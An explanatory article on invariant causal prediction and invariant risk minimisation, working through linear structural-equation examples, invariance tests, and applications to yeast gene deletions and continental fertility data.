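# Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation: learning predictors that stay accurate across environments

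## What does it mean for a predictor to be stable across environments?

Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation are methods from statistics and machine learning for building predictors that stay accurate when circumstances change. A predictor takes inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the activity of a few thousand genes, and returns an estimate of a target, written Y. Both methods need data from several environments. An environment is a condition under which people collect data, such as a particular hospital, time period or experiment, and each has its own joint distribution of inputs and target.

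Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests every subset of the measured variables for a relation to the target that holds in all environments and reports the variables that appear in every accepted subset. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, learns a representation of the inputs (a set of features computed from them) on which the same final layer is optimal in every training environment. Counterfactual normalisation starts from a causal graph that the modeller already knows and drops or adjusts the inputs whose connection to the target may change, so it doesn't require data from several environments.

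### Ordinary training and the cow on the beach

The default method in machine learning is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the data, scores each candidate predictor by its average loss (a measure of how far its predictions are from the truth), and keeps the one with the lowest average. ERM assumes that future examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) notes that no other method does better in the long run if this assumption holds and one knows nothing else about the problem.

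Arjovsky and his co-authors illustrate the trouble with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these pictures can get a low error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The background is an unstable feature: its relation to the target differs between environments. (Much of the literature says "spurious".)

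Now suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. This is a useful clue that the link between cows and grass differs between the countries, unlike the link between cows and their shape. Shuffling the two collections together, which is common practice, discards this information.

Arjovsky points out in the thesis that with unlimited data from just one of these countries, ERM would still learn to rely on the animal's shape, because shape always matches the label, while grass only usually does. The failure in the cow example comes from limited data, combined with networks that have more parameters than examples and tend to learn the simplest pattern. In worse cases, including the running example below, even unlimited data does not help.

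Shortcuts of this kind persist in models newer than the older image classifiers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, on 124 types of spurious correlation found in real image questions. The best model answered 37.1% correctly. The questions came from errors that one such model, GPT-4o, had already made, so the score is a poor guide to how often shortcuts cause errors in ordinary use, and the models date from mid-2025. But *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness. A model may report an object that isn't in the picture because of the background.

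### Risk in environments nobody has sampled

To say what a better predictor would achieve, write R_e(f) for the expected loss of a predictor f in environment e. The out-of-distribution risk of f is its worst expected loss over all the environments that might turn up, seen or unseen:

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), over every e in the set of all environments.

Averaging the error over environments seems less pessimistic than taking the maximum, but Arjovsky points out that it requires a probability for each possible environment, which people rarely have in usable form. The maximum also has a defect. If one environment is noisier than the rest, it determines the maximum, so two predictors that do equally badly there look equal even if one is much better elsewhere. Someone who expects future environments to occur in the same proportions as past ones, and who cares only about the average, has little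 reason to use anything other than ERM.

The definition is also incomplete until we specify the set of environments. If anything can change between environments, no predictor can be relied on to remain stable. The theory behind ICP and IRM uses a causal model to specify which environments belong to the set.

### Structural equations, interventions and a running example

A structural equation model has one equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes (also called its parents) and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another, and in the standard case no variable indirectly causes itself. The equations are written with an arrow instead of an equals sign because they work like lines of a program, and running them in order produces one data point. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, and running the altered program produces data from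 a new environment.

From here on, we use a slightly more general version of an example from Arjovsky and colleagues' paper. N(0, s) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s.

- X1 ← N(0, s)
- Y ← X1 + N(0, t)
- X2 ← Y + N(0, v)

So X1 is the only direct cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. The task is to predict Y from X1, X2, or both, with a linear predictor that minimises expected squared error.

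With one input, the least-squares coefficient is the covariance of that input with Y, divided by the variance of the input. For X1 this gives s/s = 1. For X2 the covariance with Y is s + t and the variance is s + t + v, so the coefficient is (s + t)/(s + t + v). With both inputs, call the coefficients a and b. The least-squares conditions are

- s·a + s·b = s
- s·a + (s + t + v)·b = s + t

The first line gives a + b = 1. Subtracting it from the second gives (t + v)·b = t, so b = t/(t + v) and a = v/(t + v). Three environments, A, B and C, are enough to see the pattern. B differs from A by an intervention on X1, and C differs from A by an intervention on X2.

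| Environment | s, t, v | X1 alone | X2 alone | Both: weight on X1 | Both: weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General form | s, t, v | 1 | (s+t)/(s+t+v) | v/(t+v) | t/(t+v) |
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 4, 1, 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

Only the regression on X1 alone has the same coefficient in every row, but it is not the most accurate. Its expected squared error is t, which is 1 in all three environments. The regression on both inputs has an error of 1/2 in A and B and 4/5 in C, because X2 carries information about the noise in Y that X1 lacks.

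ERM therefore uses X2. Trained on equal amounts of data from A, B and C, it learns 2/3·X1 + 1/3·X2, whose error is 5/9 in A and B and 8/9 in C. This predictor beats the causal predictor in every training environment, and more data from those environments would not change the result. In the original version of the example, v is 1, and s and t are both 10 in one training environment and both 20 in the other. The best weight on X2 is then 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second, so the cause gets little weight.

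Next, an experimenter intervenes to fix X2 at one million. X2 is not a cause of Y, so Y keeps its mean of zero and its variance of s + t. The predictor that uses X1 alone is also unaffected, and its error is still 1. The predictor fitted on X2 alone in environment A now returns about 667,000 for every case, and the one fitted on both inputs in A returns about 500,000. The pooled ERM predictor returns about 333,000, and its expected squared error is around 10^11.

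Being cautious during training does not help much. Robust optimisation, which minimises the worst error among the training environments, would choose 4/5·X1 + 1/5·X2 here (the best fit for C), and this predictor would predict about 200,000 after the intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the robust solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. In their terms, the method interpolates between the training environments, but the problem requires extrapolation.

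If X2 may take any value, every predictor that puts weight on it has infinite out-of-distribution risk. If the variance of X1 may also grow without limit, every predictor whose weight on X1 differs from 1 has infinite risk too. This leaves only the coefficients 1 and 0, which are those in the structural equation of Y. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the general result for linear models, which is that the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case squared error over all environments that neither act directly on Y nor change the mechanism between the inputs and Y. The causal coefficients may not be the best choice over a milder set of environments. For example, a forecaster who was sure of meeting only A, B and C would do better to use X2.

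### Why the mechanism of the target stays the same

The argument relies on the assumption that changing the equation for X1 or X2 leaves the equation for Y unchanged. Economists and statisticians call this autonomy or modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a garden hose. Turning it on wets the ground but does not change how rain wets the ground.

Once the direct causes of Y are known, the distribution of Y depends only on the function in its equation and on its noise term. Under autonomy, if no environment changes either, that conditional distribution is the same in all of them, however the inputs change. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo proposed in the 1940s that causal variables imply invariance. According to Bühlmann, the reverse inference, from observed invariance to causes, got no serious attention until the work on ICP.

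The two papers differ on how much of the equation for Y must stay fixed. Peters and colleagues assume no intervention on Y in their main results. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the variance of Y's noise to change within a finite range, because the best prediction of Y from its causes stays the same when only the noise level changes. In the running example, t is 1 throughout, so both conditions hold.

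Autonomy is an assumption about the world and can be false. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), which treats modularity as an approximation, gives the example of an immune system that may change its own response to a virus over time with no outside intervention. Economists call this difficulty the Lucas critique, which *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) mentions in this context. People adapt their behaviour to a new policy, so a relation that held before the policy may not hold under it.

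### Invariant across which environments?

Calling a relation invariant means little without specifying the environments. Bühlmann distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger set in which someone will use the predictor. For example, if the data cover ten countries and the predictor will be used in all the others, a statistical test can check invariance only across those ten.

The table shows that which predictors look stable depends on which environments are available. With only A and B, the regression on both inputs has weights of 1/2 and 1/2 and the same error in each environment. These data give no reason to exclude X2, because the mechanism that produces X2 from Y is the same in both. That mechanism changes in C, so adding C rules X2 out. With only A and C, however, using no inputs passes as invariant, as does using X1 alone, because Y has mean 0 and variance 2 in both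 environments. With all three, X1 alone is the only choice of inputs for which the distribution of Y given those inputs stays the same.

A set of variables is invariant if the target Y has the same conditional distribution given those variables in every environment considered. There are usually several such sets. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that the direct causes of Y always form an invariant set when no environment intervenes on Y, and that adding variables that are not direct or indirect effects of Y gives further invariant sets. Peters and colleagues observe that in the extreme case of a single environment with normally distributed data, every subset of the inputs is invariant.

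### Equal feature distributions are a different aim

In much of the work on domain adaptation, the field concerned with carrying a predictor from one environment (a "domain") to another, "invariant representations" has a different meaning. There it refers to features whose distribution is the same in every environment. ICP and IRM allow that distribution to vary, but require the target to depend on the features in the same way in every environment.

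The two can conflict. In the running example, X1 has variance 1 in environment A and 4 in B, so a method that matches feature distributions has to reject it, though it is the one true cause. The only linear combinations of the inputs with equal distributions in A and B are multiples of X2 − X1. The cause cancels out of that difference, leaving only the two noise terms. Predicting Y from it gives an expected squared error of 1.5 in A and 4.5 in B, compared with 1 for X1. If environment C is included, only the zero combination has the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky's thesis has a variant in which the mean of X1 shifts, which he likens to a changing proportion of cows. He concludes that matching would leave a constant, with no predictive power.

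A change in class proportions causes problems even without a causal model. Suppose 50% of examples are positive in the source environment, where labels are available, and 90% are positive in the target environment. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that is perfect on the source then calls half of the target examples positive, so it can be right on at most 60% of them, made up of the 50% it calls positive and the 10% that are negative. Always predicting "positive" would be right on 90%. Arjovsky and colleagues, who gave this example, put the classifier's maximum accuracy at 20%, which looks like a mistake.

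*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) turns this into a bound. If the label distributions of the two environments are a distance d_Y apart, and their feature distributions are a smaller distance d_Z apart, then the source and target errors add up to at least ½(d_Y − d_Z)². Matching the feature distributions perfectly makes d_Z zero, so the errors add up to at least ½d_Y², and the smaller the source error, the larger the minimum target error.

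Some methods match the distribution of features separately within each class, so differences in class proportions no longer matter. They have the same difficulty when the mix of examples within a class differs between environments. Suppose the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and one environment has more threes than another. The shapes within the lower class are then distributed differently, so the match fails, even though a three belongs to the lower class in both environments.

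## How does invariant causal prediction choose its variables?

ICP starts from an assumption that doesn't mention causes. Peters and colleagues suppose that a single linear equation for Y holds in every environment:

Y = μ + γ*·X + ε

X is the list of all p measured inputs, μ is a constant, and γ* is a list of coefficients, some of which may be zero. S* is the set of inputs whose coefficients are not zero. The inputs may have any distribution in any environment. The noise ε must have mean zero and the same distribution in every environment, and it must be independent of the inputs in S*.

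In a linear structural equation model, the direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if the analyst has measured all the relevant variables and no environment involves an intervention on Y. The equation above is then the structural equation of Y. The analyst needs to know which environment each observation came from, but not which variables differ between environments or why.

For any candidate set S, the null hypothesis is that S could be S*. Suppose we regress Y on the variables in S separately in each environment, with unlimited data. The hypothesis is true if the coefficients are the same everywhere and the residuals (what is left of Y after subtracting the prediction) have the same distribution everywhere and are independent of the variables in S. The method then has three steps:

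1. For every subset S of the inputs, including the empty set, test this hypothesis at level α, so that the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α.
2. Output the variables that appear in every accepted set. If the tests reject every set, output the empty set.
3. For each accepted set, compute a confidence region for its regression coefficients from the pooled data, giving every variable outside the set a coefficient of zero. The union of these regions is the confidence set for the causal coefficients.

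An accepted set is only one that the invariance test did not reject, so a variable's presence in one accepted set is weak evidence that it is a cause. The method therefore takes the intersection of the accepted sets, which keeps only the variables that appear in all of them. The plain form of the method tests every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra input, so it suits problems with few inputs.

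### Why false causes are rare in the output

Call the output Ŝ. The guarantee takes three lines to prove:

- If the test accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection, so Ŝ lies within S*.
- The hypothesis for S* is true by assumption, so the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α.
- Therefore Ŝ lies within S* with probability at least 1 − α.

ICP needs no correction for running 2^p tests because the proof relies only on the test of S*. As long as S* is accepted, the intersection can't grow beyond it. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the intersection, while wrongly rejecting one may enlarge it, but not beyond S*.

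The confidence set for the coefficients misses γ* only if the test rejects S* or the region computed for S* does not contain γ*. Each of these events has probability at most α, so the confidence set contains γ* with probability at least 1 − 2α. With α = 0.05, the guarantee is 95% for the variables and 90% for the coefficients.

The guarantee only limits the probability of including false causes, so a procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it. When there is only one environment, the hypothesis for the empty set is true, so ICP returns the empty set with probability at least 1 − α.

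### Two ways to test a set

Peters and colleagues propose two tests for linear models. Both check a slightly weaker hypothesis, that the coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every environment. The weaker hypothesis is true whenever the full one is, so the guarantee still holds, but the tests can miss differences in the shape of the noise distribution.

Method I uses a test that Chow published in 1960. For each environment e, it fits a least-squares regression on the data from all the other environments and uses the result to predict Y in e. Let D be the list of prediction errors for the n_e observations in e. If the coefficients and the noise variance are the same everywhere and the noise is normal, then

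Dᵀ Σ⁻¹ D / (σ̂² n_e)

has an F distribution with n_e and n − n_e − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the total number of observations, |S| is the number of variables in S, and σ̂² is the noise variance estimated outside e. The matrix Σ allows for two sources of error, the fresh noise in e and the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. With X_e for the table of inputs in e and X_−e for the table of inputs elsewhere (each with a column of ones for the constant), it is I + X_e(X_−eᵀX_−e)⁻¹X_eᵀ. The method rejects S if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments. Inverting Σ is slow for large samples, so the authors suggest using a random few hundred observations from e.

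Method II fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals across environments. For each environment, a t-test checks whether the mean residual is the same inside and outside that environment, and an F-test does the same for the variance. After correcting each kind of test for the number of environments, the method takes twice the smaller of the two p-values and rejects S if the result is below α. The method is approximate because it ignores sampling error in the fitted coefficients, but it is faster and extends easily to yes-or-no targets.

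Method II can also miss a large change. Suppose Y rises by one unit per unit of X in one environment and falls by one unit per unit of X in another. Both environments have the same amount of data, the same noise distribution, and the same distribution of X, which is symmetric around zero. The pooled slope is then zero, and the residuals have the same mean and variance in both environments, so {X} passes the test even though the relation has reversed.

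### The running example

In the running example, X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and environments B and C differ from A by interventions on X1 and X2 respectively. For each set of variables, the table gives the residual variance of the best regression in each environment and the result that a perfect test would give.

| Set | Residual variance in A, B, C | A and B | A and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
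| Empty | 2, 5, 2 | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| {X1} | 1, 1, 1 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| {X2} | 2/3, 5/6, 4/3 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| {X1, X2} | 1/2, 1/2, 4/5 | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Output | | {X1} | empty | {X1} |

With A and B, the set {X1, X2} passes, but X2 still drops out of the output because {X1} passes without it.

Adding C rules out {X1, X2}. This leaves the output unchanged but shrinks the confidence set for the coefficient of X1. With A and B alone, the accepted sets give coefficients of 1 and 1/2, so an interval covering both must run from a little below 1/2 to a little above 1. With C included, only values near 1 remain.

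With only environments A and C, the empty set passes the test, so the intersection of all passing sets is empty. ICP therefore cannot identify any causes of Y from environments in which the distribution of Y looks the same.

In practice, the tests need enough data to reject the wrong sets. Suppose we have 100 observations from each of A and B and use Method II with α = 0.05. The pooled regression on X2 has a coefficient of 7/9, and its residual variances are about 0.70 in A and 0.85 in B. By a standard approximation, the test rejects {X2} only about one time in eight. Otherwise, {X1} and {X2} usually both pass, and because they share no variable, the output is empty. To reject {X2} four times in five, we would need roughly 1,000 observations per environment.

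ICP is most often criticised for this loss of power. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) says that the loss results from taking the intersection and depends heavily on which environments are available. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that power can be limited at moderate sample sizes.

*On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) recovers some of the lost information by computing, for every subset of variables at once, an upper bound on the number of false causes and a lower bound on the number of true ones. In a simulation with ten candidate variables, the lower bound for the full set averaged 3.24, so the analyst learned that at least three or so were causes, even where ICP could not identify them.

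### What if the assumptions are wrong?

If an environment affects Y directly, or an unmeasured variable affects both Y and one of its causes, the direct causes may no longer form an invariant set. In many such cases no set is invariant. With enough data, the tests then reject every set and the output is empty, which is uninformative but not false.

The worse case is that the direct causes fail the test and some other set passes. Peters and colleagues assume faithfulness, which means that effects do not cancel exactly and leave variables looking unrelated. Under this assumption, they prove that if any set passes, so does a set containing only direct or indirect causes of Y. The output therefore contains no effects of Y, and at worst the method mistakes an indirect cause for a direct one.

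This result assumes that the tests detect any change in the distribution of Y given the variables in S. Tests based only on linear regressions can do worse, as an example below shows.

### Simulated data: few false causes, moderate recovery

Peters and colleagues drew 100 random settings and generated 1,000 data sets from each. The data came from linear models with normal noise and between 5 and 40 variables, in two environments of 100 to 500 observations each. In the second environment, they changed the noise, and sometimes the coefficients, of one or more variables. The changed variables could include the target, so some data sets broke ICP's assumption.

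ICP kept the probability of naming any false cause at 0.05, and often lower. For each of the other methods compared, that probability reached 0.4 or more in some settings. These methods included ordinary regression, which does not distinguish causes from effects, and several methods for reconstructing the causal graph.

ICP was best at recovering the exact set of direct causes in 23 of the 100 settings. LiNGAM, which infers causal directions from departures from the normal distribution, was best in 54, and a graph-search method that was given the variables intervened on was best in 14. LiNGAM's success is a little surprising, since the noise within each environment was normal. Pooling two environments with different variances produces non-normal data, but the authors note that no theory justifies applying LiNGAM to such a mixture.

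ICP suits someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Someone who wants a single best guess at the causes would often have done better with LiNGAM in these simulations.

### Gene deletions in yeast

The main test of ICP on real data used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The data included 160 samples of ordinary (wild-type) yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each had a single gene deleted. Researchers could use the deletions to check ICP's results. If ICP selected gene 5954 as a cause of gene 4710, for example, they could check whether the activity of gene 4710 was unusual in the strain without gene 5954.

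They treated the wild-type samples as one environment and the deletion strains together as the other. *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021) explains that activity varies more across the deletion strains than across the wild-type samples because deleting a gene also disturbs the genes downstream of it. ICP needs such differences between environments to reject the empty set.

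Peters and colleagues split the deletion strains into three groups. For each prediction, they left out the group containing the strain they would use to check it, so that the prediction did not use the result it was tested on. They also left out any strain missing the target gene, since deleting that gene would be an intervention on Y.

There are too many subsets of 6,169 candidate causes to test them all, so for each target the authors first chose ten candidates using boosting, a regression technique that adds predictors step by step. They then ran Method II on sets of at most three of these, which leaves 176 sets to test. They divided a significance level of 0.01 by 1,479 to allow for the number of deleted genes, and made no prediction unless at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. They kept only the results with a single identified cause.

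A prediction counted as correct if, after the deletion, the target's activity fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its wild-type distribution. The deleted gene's own measured activity also had to be similarly extreme, as it was in all but 38 strains. A random guess would meet these criteria 9.2% of the time.

ICP made eight predictions that the authors could check, and six were correct. If the guesses were independent, random guessing would do at least this well about once in 70,000 tries. The authors took the eight highest-ranked pairs from each rival method for comparison:

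| Method | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| ICP, Method I | 6 |
| ICP, Method II | 6 |
| Graph search using both kinds of sample | 2 |
| Graph search using wild-type samples only | 2 |
| Correlation, pooled samples | 2 |
| Correlation, wild-type samples only | 1 |

The result depends somewhat on the settings. With a different method of choosing the ten candidates, Method II got five out of eight predictions right. When the authors lowered the threshold for a good fit from 0.1 to 0.01, it got nine out of 21 right. This is still far above chance, but most of the additional predictions were wrong. The authors had expected something like this, because the threshold is meant to discard targets for which the model's assumptions fail.

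Eight predictions is also very few. With 1,479 deletions and 6,170 genes, a rate of 9.2% means that more than 800,000 pairs meet the criterion for an effect. Many of these effects are presumably indirect, and ICP looks for direct ones, but it clearly misses nearly everything. The check also can't separate direct effects from indirect ones, so the six successes show that ICP found causes, but not that those causes are direct.

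Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues returned to these data in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016). According to Bühlmann's summary of the results, they counted only strong effects, where the deletion pushed the causal gene's activity outside its previously observed range. ICP's first five predictions were correct, as were seven of the first nine. This supports the original finding under a stricter criterion, but it isn't an independent replication, because the experiments are the same.

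### Nonlinear relations

Genes and people rarely follow straight lines, and linear ICP can fail badly when the true relation is curved. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example in which it names an effect as a cause. Let the environment shift X1, and let U and V be independent normal noise terms with equal variance:

- Y ← X1 + ½X1² + U
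- X2 ← ½X1² − X1 + Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives X2 = X1² + U + V, so Y − X1 − ½X2 = ½(U − V). The X1² term cancels, leaving only noise that is independent of both X1 and X2, so the linear regression on {X1, X2} passes in every environment. The regression on X1 alone fails because a straight line can't fit the curve and its residuals change as X1 shifts. With unlimited data, {X1, X2} is the only set that passes, so ICP reports X2 as a cause of Y. The cancellation requires finely tuned coefficients, but it shows that the coverage guarantee depends on the linear model being correct.

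The nonlinear version replaces the comparison of linear regressions with a direct test of whether S is an invariant set. S is invariant if Y is independent of E, the environment an observation came from, given the variables in S. E may also be continuous, such as time, as long as it is neither a direct cause nor an effect of Y. The intersection and the proof of coverage are the same as before.

The hard part is testing conditional independence. Shah and Peters proved that no test can hold its error rate for all distributions and still have power to detect dependence, so every usable test assumes that the relation is simple in some respect. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six:

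- A kernel test measures the dependence between Y and E given S, using flexible similarity functions.
- A residual prediction test regresses Y on nonlinear functions of S and checks whether E and S can still predict anything about the residuals.
- Invariant environment prediction checks whether adding Y to S helps to predict E on held-out data.
- Invariant target prediction checks whether adding E to S helps to predict Y. It can't detect an environment that changes only the amount of noise in Y.
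- The invariant residual distribution test resembles Method II, with a nonlinear regression on the pooled data. It can miss a reversed slope for the same reason.
- Invariant conditional quantile prediction estimates, for example, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of Y given S, and checks whether Y exceeds them equally often in every environment.

In more than 27,000 simulations on a graph of six variables, all six tests kept the rate of false causes at about 5% or lower. The invariant residual distribution test was the most dependable, with results close to the best for every target.

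Recovery was poor for targets with several causes. Each output's score was the number of variables it shared with the true set, divided by the number in either set, so a perfect answer scored 1. The best methods averaged about a third for a target with one cause and about a tenth for a target with three. The overall average was higher, at around 0.4, only because two of the six targets had no causes, so an empty output was correct for them.

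The low rate of false causes is also partly due to luck. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that the tests may reject the true set more often than they should. The output can still contain no false causes if the tests also reject every other set, or if the sets they accept have no variable in common. For one target, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made recovery worse, because small biases in the fitted regressions became statistically significant and led the tests to reject the true set. Patel met a similar problem nine years later. Two natural designs for an invariance test had error rates far from their nominal level, and the design he chose reduced the excess of false rejections without removing it. The coverage theorem's guarantee depends on a reliable test, and no known test is reliable in general for nonlinear relations.

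Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest using the linear version if there is strong reason to believe the relation is linear, because it should have more power. Otherwise, an analyst can try the linear version first and use the nonlinear one if the tests reject every linear model, correcting for having tried both.

### Fertility rates across continents

Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied the nonlinear method to United Nations data on fertility rates. They had nine candidate causes, including infant mortality, under-five mortality, GDP per capita and the share of people living in cities. The environments were six continents. Using the quantile test with α = 0.1, they report three accepted sets:

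- under-five mortality
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No variable appears in all three sets, so the output is empty. Infant mortality and under-five mortality are so closely correlated that either can replace the other, so the intersection includes neither.

The authors' remedy is to use defining sets. A defining set shares at least one variable with every accepted set, and it loses this property if any of its variables is removed. If the test accepts the true set of causes, every defining set must contain at least one true cause. One of the seven defining sets here consists of infant mortality and under-five mortality. So, with 90% confidence, at least one of the two is a direct cause of fertility, though we can't tell which from the data.

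The accepted models also give a range for the effect of an intervention. For most African countries in 2013, every accepted model predicted that reducing child mortality to European levels would lower fertility.

No experiment can check this directly, so the authors tested the method by leaving out one continent at a time, fitting the models on the other five, and predicting how fertility in each country of the missing continent had changed between 1973 and 2008. The method's intervals, which had a guaranteed coverage of 80%, contained the true change 88% of the time. Intervals from a random forest, a standard nonlinear regression method, using all nine variables contained it 61% of the time.

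Coverage alone makes ICP look somewhat better than it is, because its intervals are unions over several models and tend to be wide. At the 95% level, a baseline that predicted the average change on the other continents had 95% coverage, compared with 99% for ICP. At the 80% level, however, the baseline's coverage fell to 68%. The random forest's intervals were clearly too narrow for predictions on a new continent.

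The causal reading requires that a country's continent affects its fertility only through the nine measured variables, which is debatable, as the authors say. *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery* (2023) analysed the same example with a different method and reached results in line with theirs. That analysis also assumes no important unmeasured causes, and the paper names religious beliefs and the political situation as two that may matter and are hard to measure.

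## When does invariant causal prediction recover all the direct causes?

ICP's coverage guarantee limits only the chance of naming a false cause. Whether ICP finds all the direct causes depends on how the environments differ. With unlimited data and error-free tests, a direct cause is missing from the output only if some set that omits it passes the test. Adding an environment can only remove sets from those that pass. So the output may grow but can't shrink, as long as the new environment doesn't change the equation for Y.

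### Which interventions are enough?

Peters and colleagues prove that ICP recovers exactly the direct causes in a linear structural equation model with normal noise if the analyst has undisturbed data plus any one of the following:

- for each input, an environment in which someone fixes that input alone at a value other than its usual mean
- for each input, an environment that changes the noise of that input alone, either by rescaling it so that its variance changes or by adding a shift
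- one further environment that disturbs the noise of every input at once, with a separate random factor or shift for each

The third case resembles gene-deletion experiments with side effects on many other genes. In all three cases, the equation for Y must stay the same.

The proof for the first case shows why such interventions work. Suppose a set passes the invariance test but omits a direct cause. The residual from regressing Y on that set is then Y's own noise plus a weighted combination of inputs. At least one input in this combination doesn't influence any of the others. Fixing that input at a new value leaves the rest of the combination unchanged, so the mean of the residual shifts and the set fails the test, which contradicts the assumption.

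Intervening on every input is a lot to ask, and it is often unnecessary. Suppose that Y has two direct causes, W and Z, and that W also influences Z:

- W ← N(0, 1)
- Z ← W + N(0, 1)
- Y ← W + Z + N(0, 1)

The table shows the effect of raising one noise variance from 1 to 4 in a second environment. In its last row, W no longer influences Z.

| Model | Noise that changes | Sets that pass | Output |
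|---|---|---|---|
| W influences Z | Z | {W, Z} | {W, Z} |
| W influences Z | W | {W}, {W, Z} | {W} |
| W and Z independent | Z | {Z}, {W, Z} | {Z} |

In the first row, a single intervention on Z identifies both causes. The residual variance rises from 2 to 5 with W alone, and the coefficient falls from 3/2 to 6/5 with Z alone, so neither set passes. In the second row, W accounts for everything that changed, so Z is not needed for invariance.

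Peters and colleagues prove a general version of the result in the first row. A direct cause of Y is the youngest if it does not influence any other direct cause, even indirectly. If all the other direct causes have arrows into the youngest one, a single intervention on the youngest is enough to identify all the direct causes. This holds with probability one when the coefficients and noise variances are drawn from a continuous distribution, which excludes exact cancellations.

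*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives an exact rule, which also covers nonlinear models. It assumes faithfulness, no hidden variables and no direct effect of the environment on Y. Under these assumptions, a direct cause of Y appears in the output if and only if the environment acts on that cause directly, or the cause directly affects another variable that the environment acts on and that is itself a direct or indirect cause of Y.

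Changes far upstream of Y may not help the method identify Y's direct causes, because it returns only the variables shared by every set that passes the invariance test. In one example, the environment acts on X1 and X2, which influence Y only through X3. The sets {X1, X2} and {X3} both pass but share no variables, so the output is empty, even though X3 is a direct cause of Y and the environments change Y.

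Invariant causal prediction cannot identify any causes from changes downstream of Y, so its output was empty for environments A and C of the running example. The intervention on X2 in C can only help rule out X2 as a cause.

ICP often gives only a partial answer on real data. Peters and colleagues analysed 4,739 American school pupils to find which of 13 attributes cause a pupil to complete a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils into two environments by distance from a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The true causes are unknown, so we can't tell how many ICP missed.

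### Interventions that cancel out

Peters and colleagues show that ICP can fail if the fixed value equals the variable's usual mean. For example, the equation for Y could still be Y ← W + Z + N(0, 1), but with Z ← −W + N(0, 1). W then raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through Z.

Without intervention, Y is the sum of two noise terms and has mean 0 and variance 2. If an experimenter fixes W at its mean of 0, Z becomes pure noise, and Y still has mean 0 and variance 2. Fixing Z at 0 instead makes Y equal to W plus noise, with the same mean and variance. The experimenter has intervened on both causes, but the empty set still passes the invariance test, so ICP identifies neither cause. Fixing Z at 5 would have moved the mean of Y to 5 and ruled out the empty set.

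In another of their examples, tests that compare only coefficients and residual variances, as Methods I and II do, miss a change in the distribution of Y. X is the only cause of Y, and a second environment multiplies X by a random factor whose square averages 1, such as a factor that is 0 half the time and √2 otherwise. The variance of Y stays the same, so these tests accept the empty set. A test that compared whole distributions would reject it, because Y is no longer normal.

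Both examples need an exact balance, which should be rare. A near balance is more plausible, and the invariance test then needs a great deal of data to reject the wrong sets.

### When the equation for Y changes

An intervention on Y changes the function in Y's equation, the distribution of its noise, or both. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) gives conditions under which the direct causes form an invariant set, including that the function and the noise distribution stay the same across environments.

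In the original version of the running example, the variances of the noise in X1 and in Y are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other, while the noise in X2 has variance 1. The residual variances are:

| Set | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 20 | 40 |
| {X1} | 10 | 20 |
| {X2} | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| {X1, X2} | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Every row differs, so with unlimited data ICP rejects every set and returns nothing. IRM can tolerate this kind of change.

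With a realistic 1,000 observations per environment, Method II almost always rejects the empty set and {X1}, because their residual variances double. But by a standard approximation it accepts {X2} more than nine times in ten, because a difference of about 2% in residual variance is too small to detect at that sample size. ICP then returns X2, an effect of Y, as a cause, which is worse than returning nothing. Rejecting {X2} reliably would take roughly 100,000 observations per environment. The coverage guarantee does not apply here, because it assumes that the noise in Y does not change.

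An analyst who knows which environments include interventions on Y can simply drop them. If the analyst doesn't know which ones do, but there are at most V of them, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set of predictors if it passes the invariance test on some selection of environments that leaves out at most V. The true set of direct causes still passes with the required probability.

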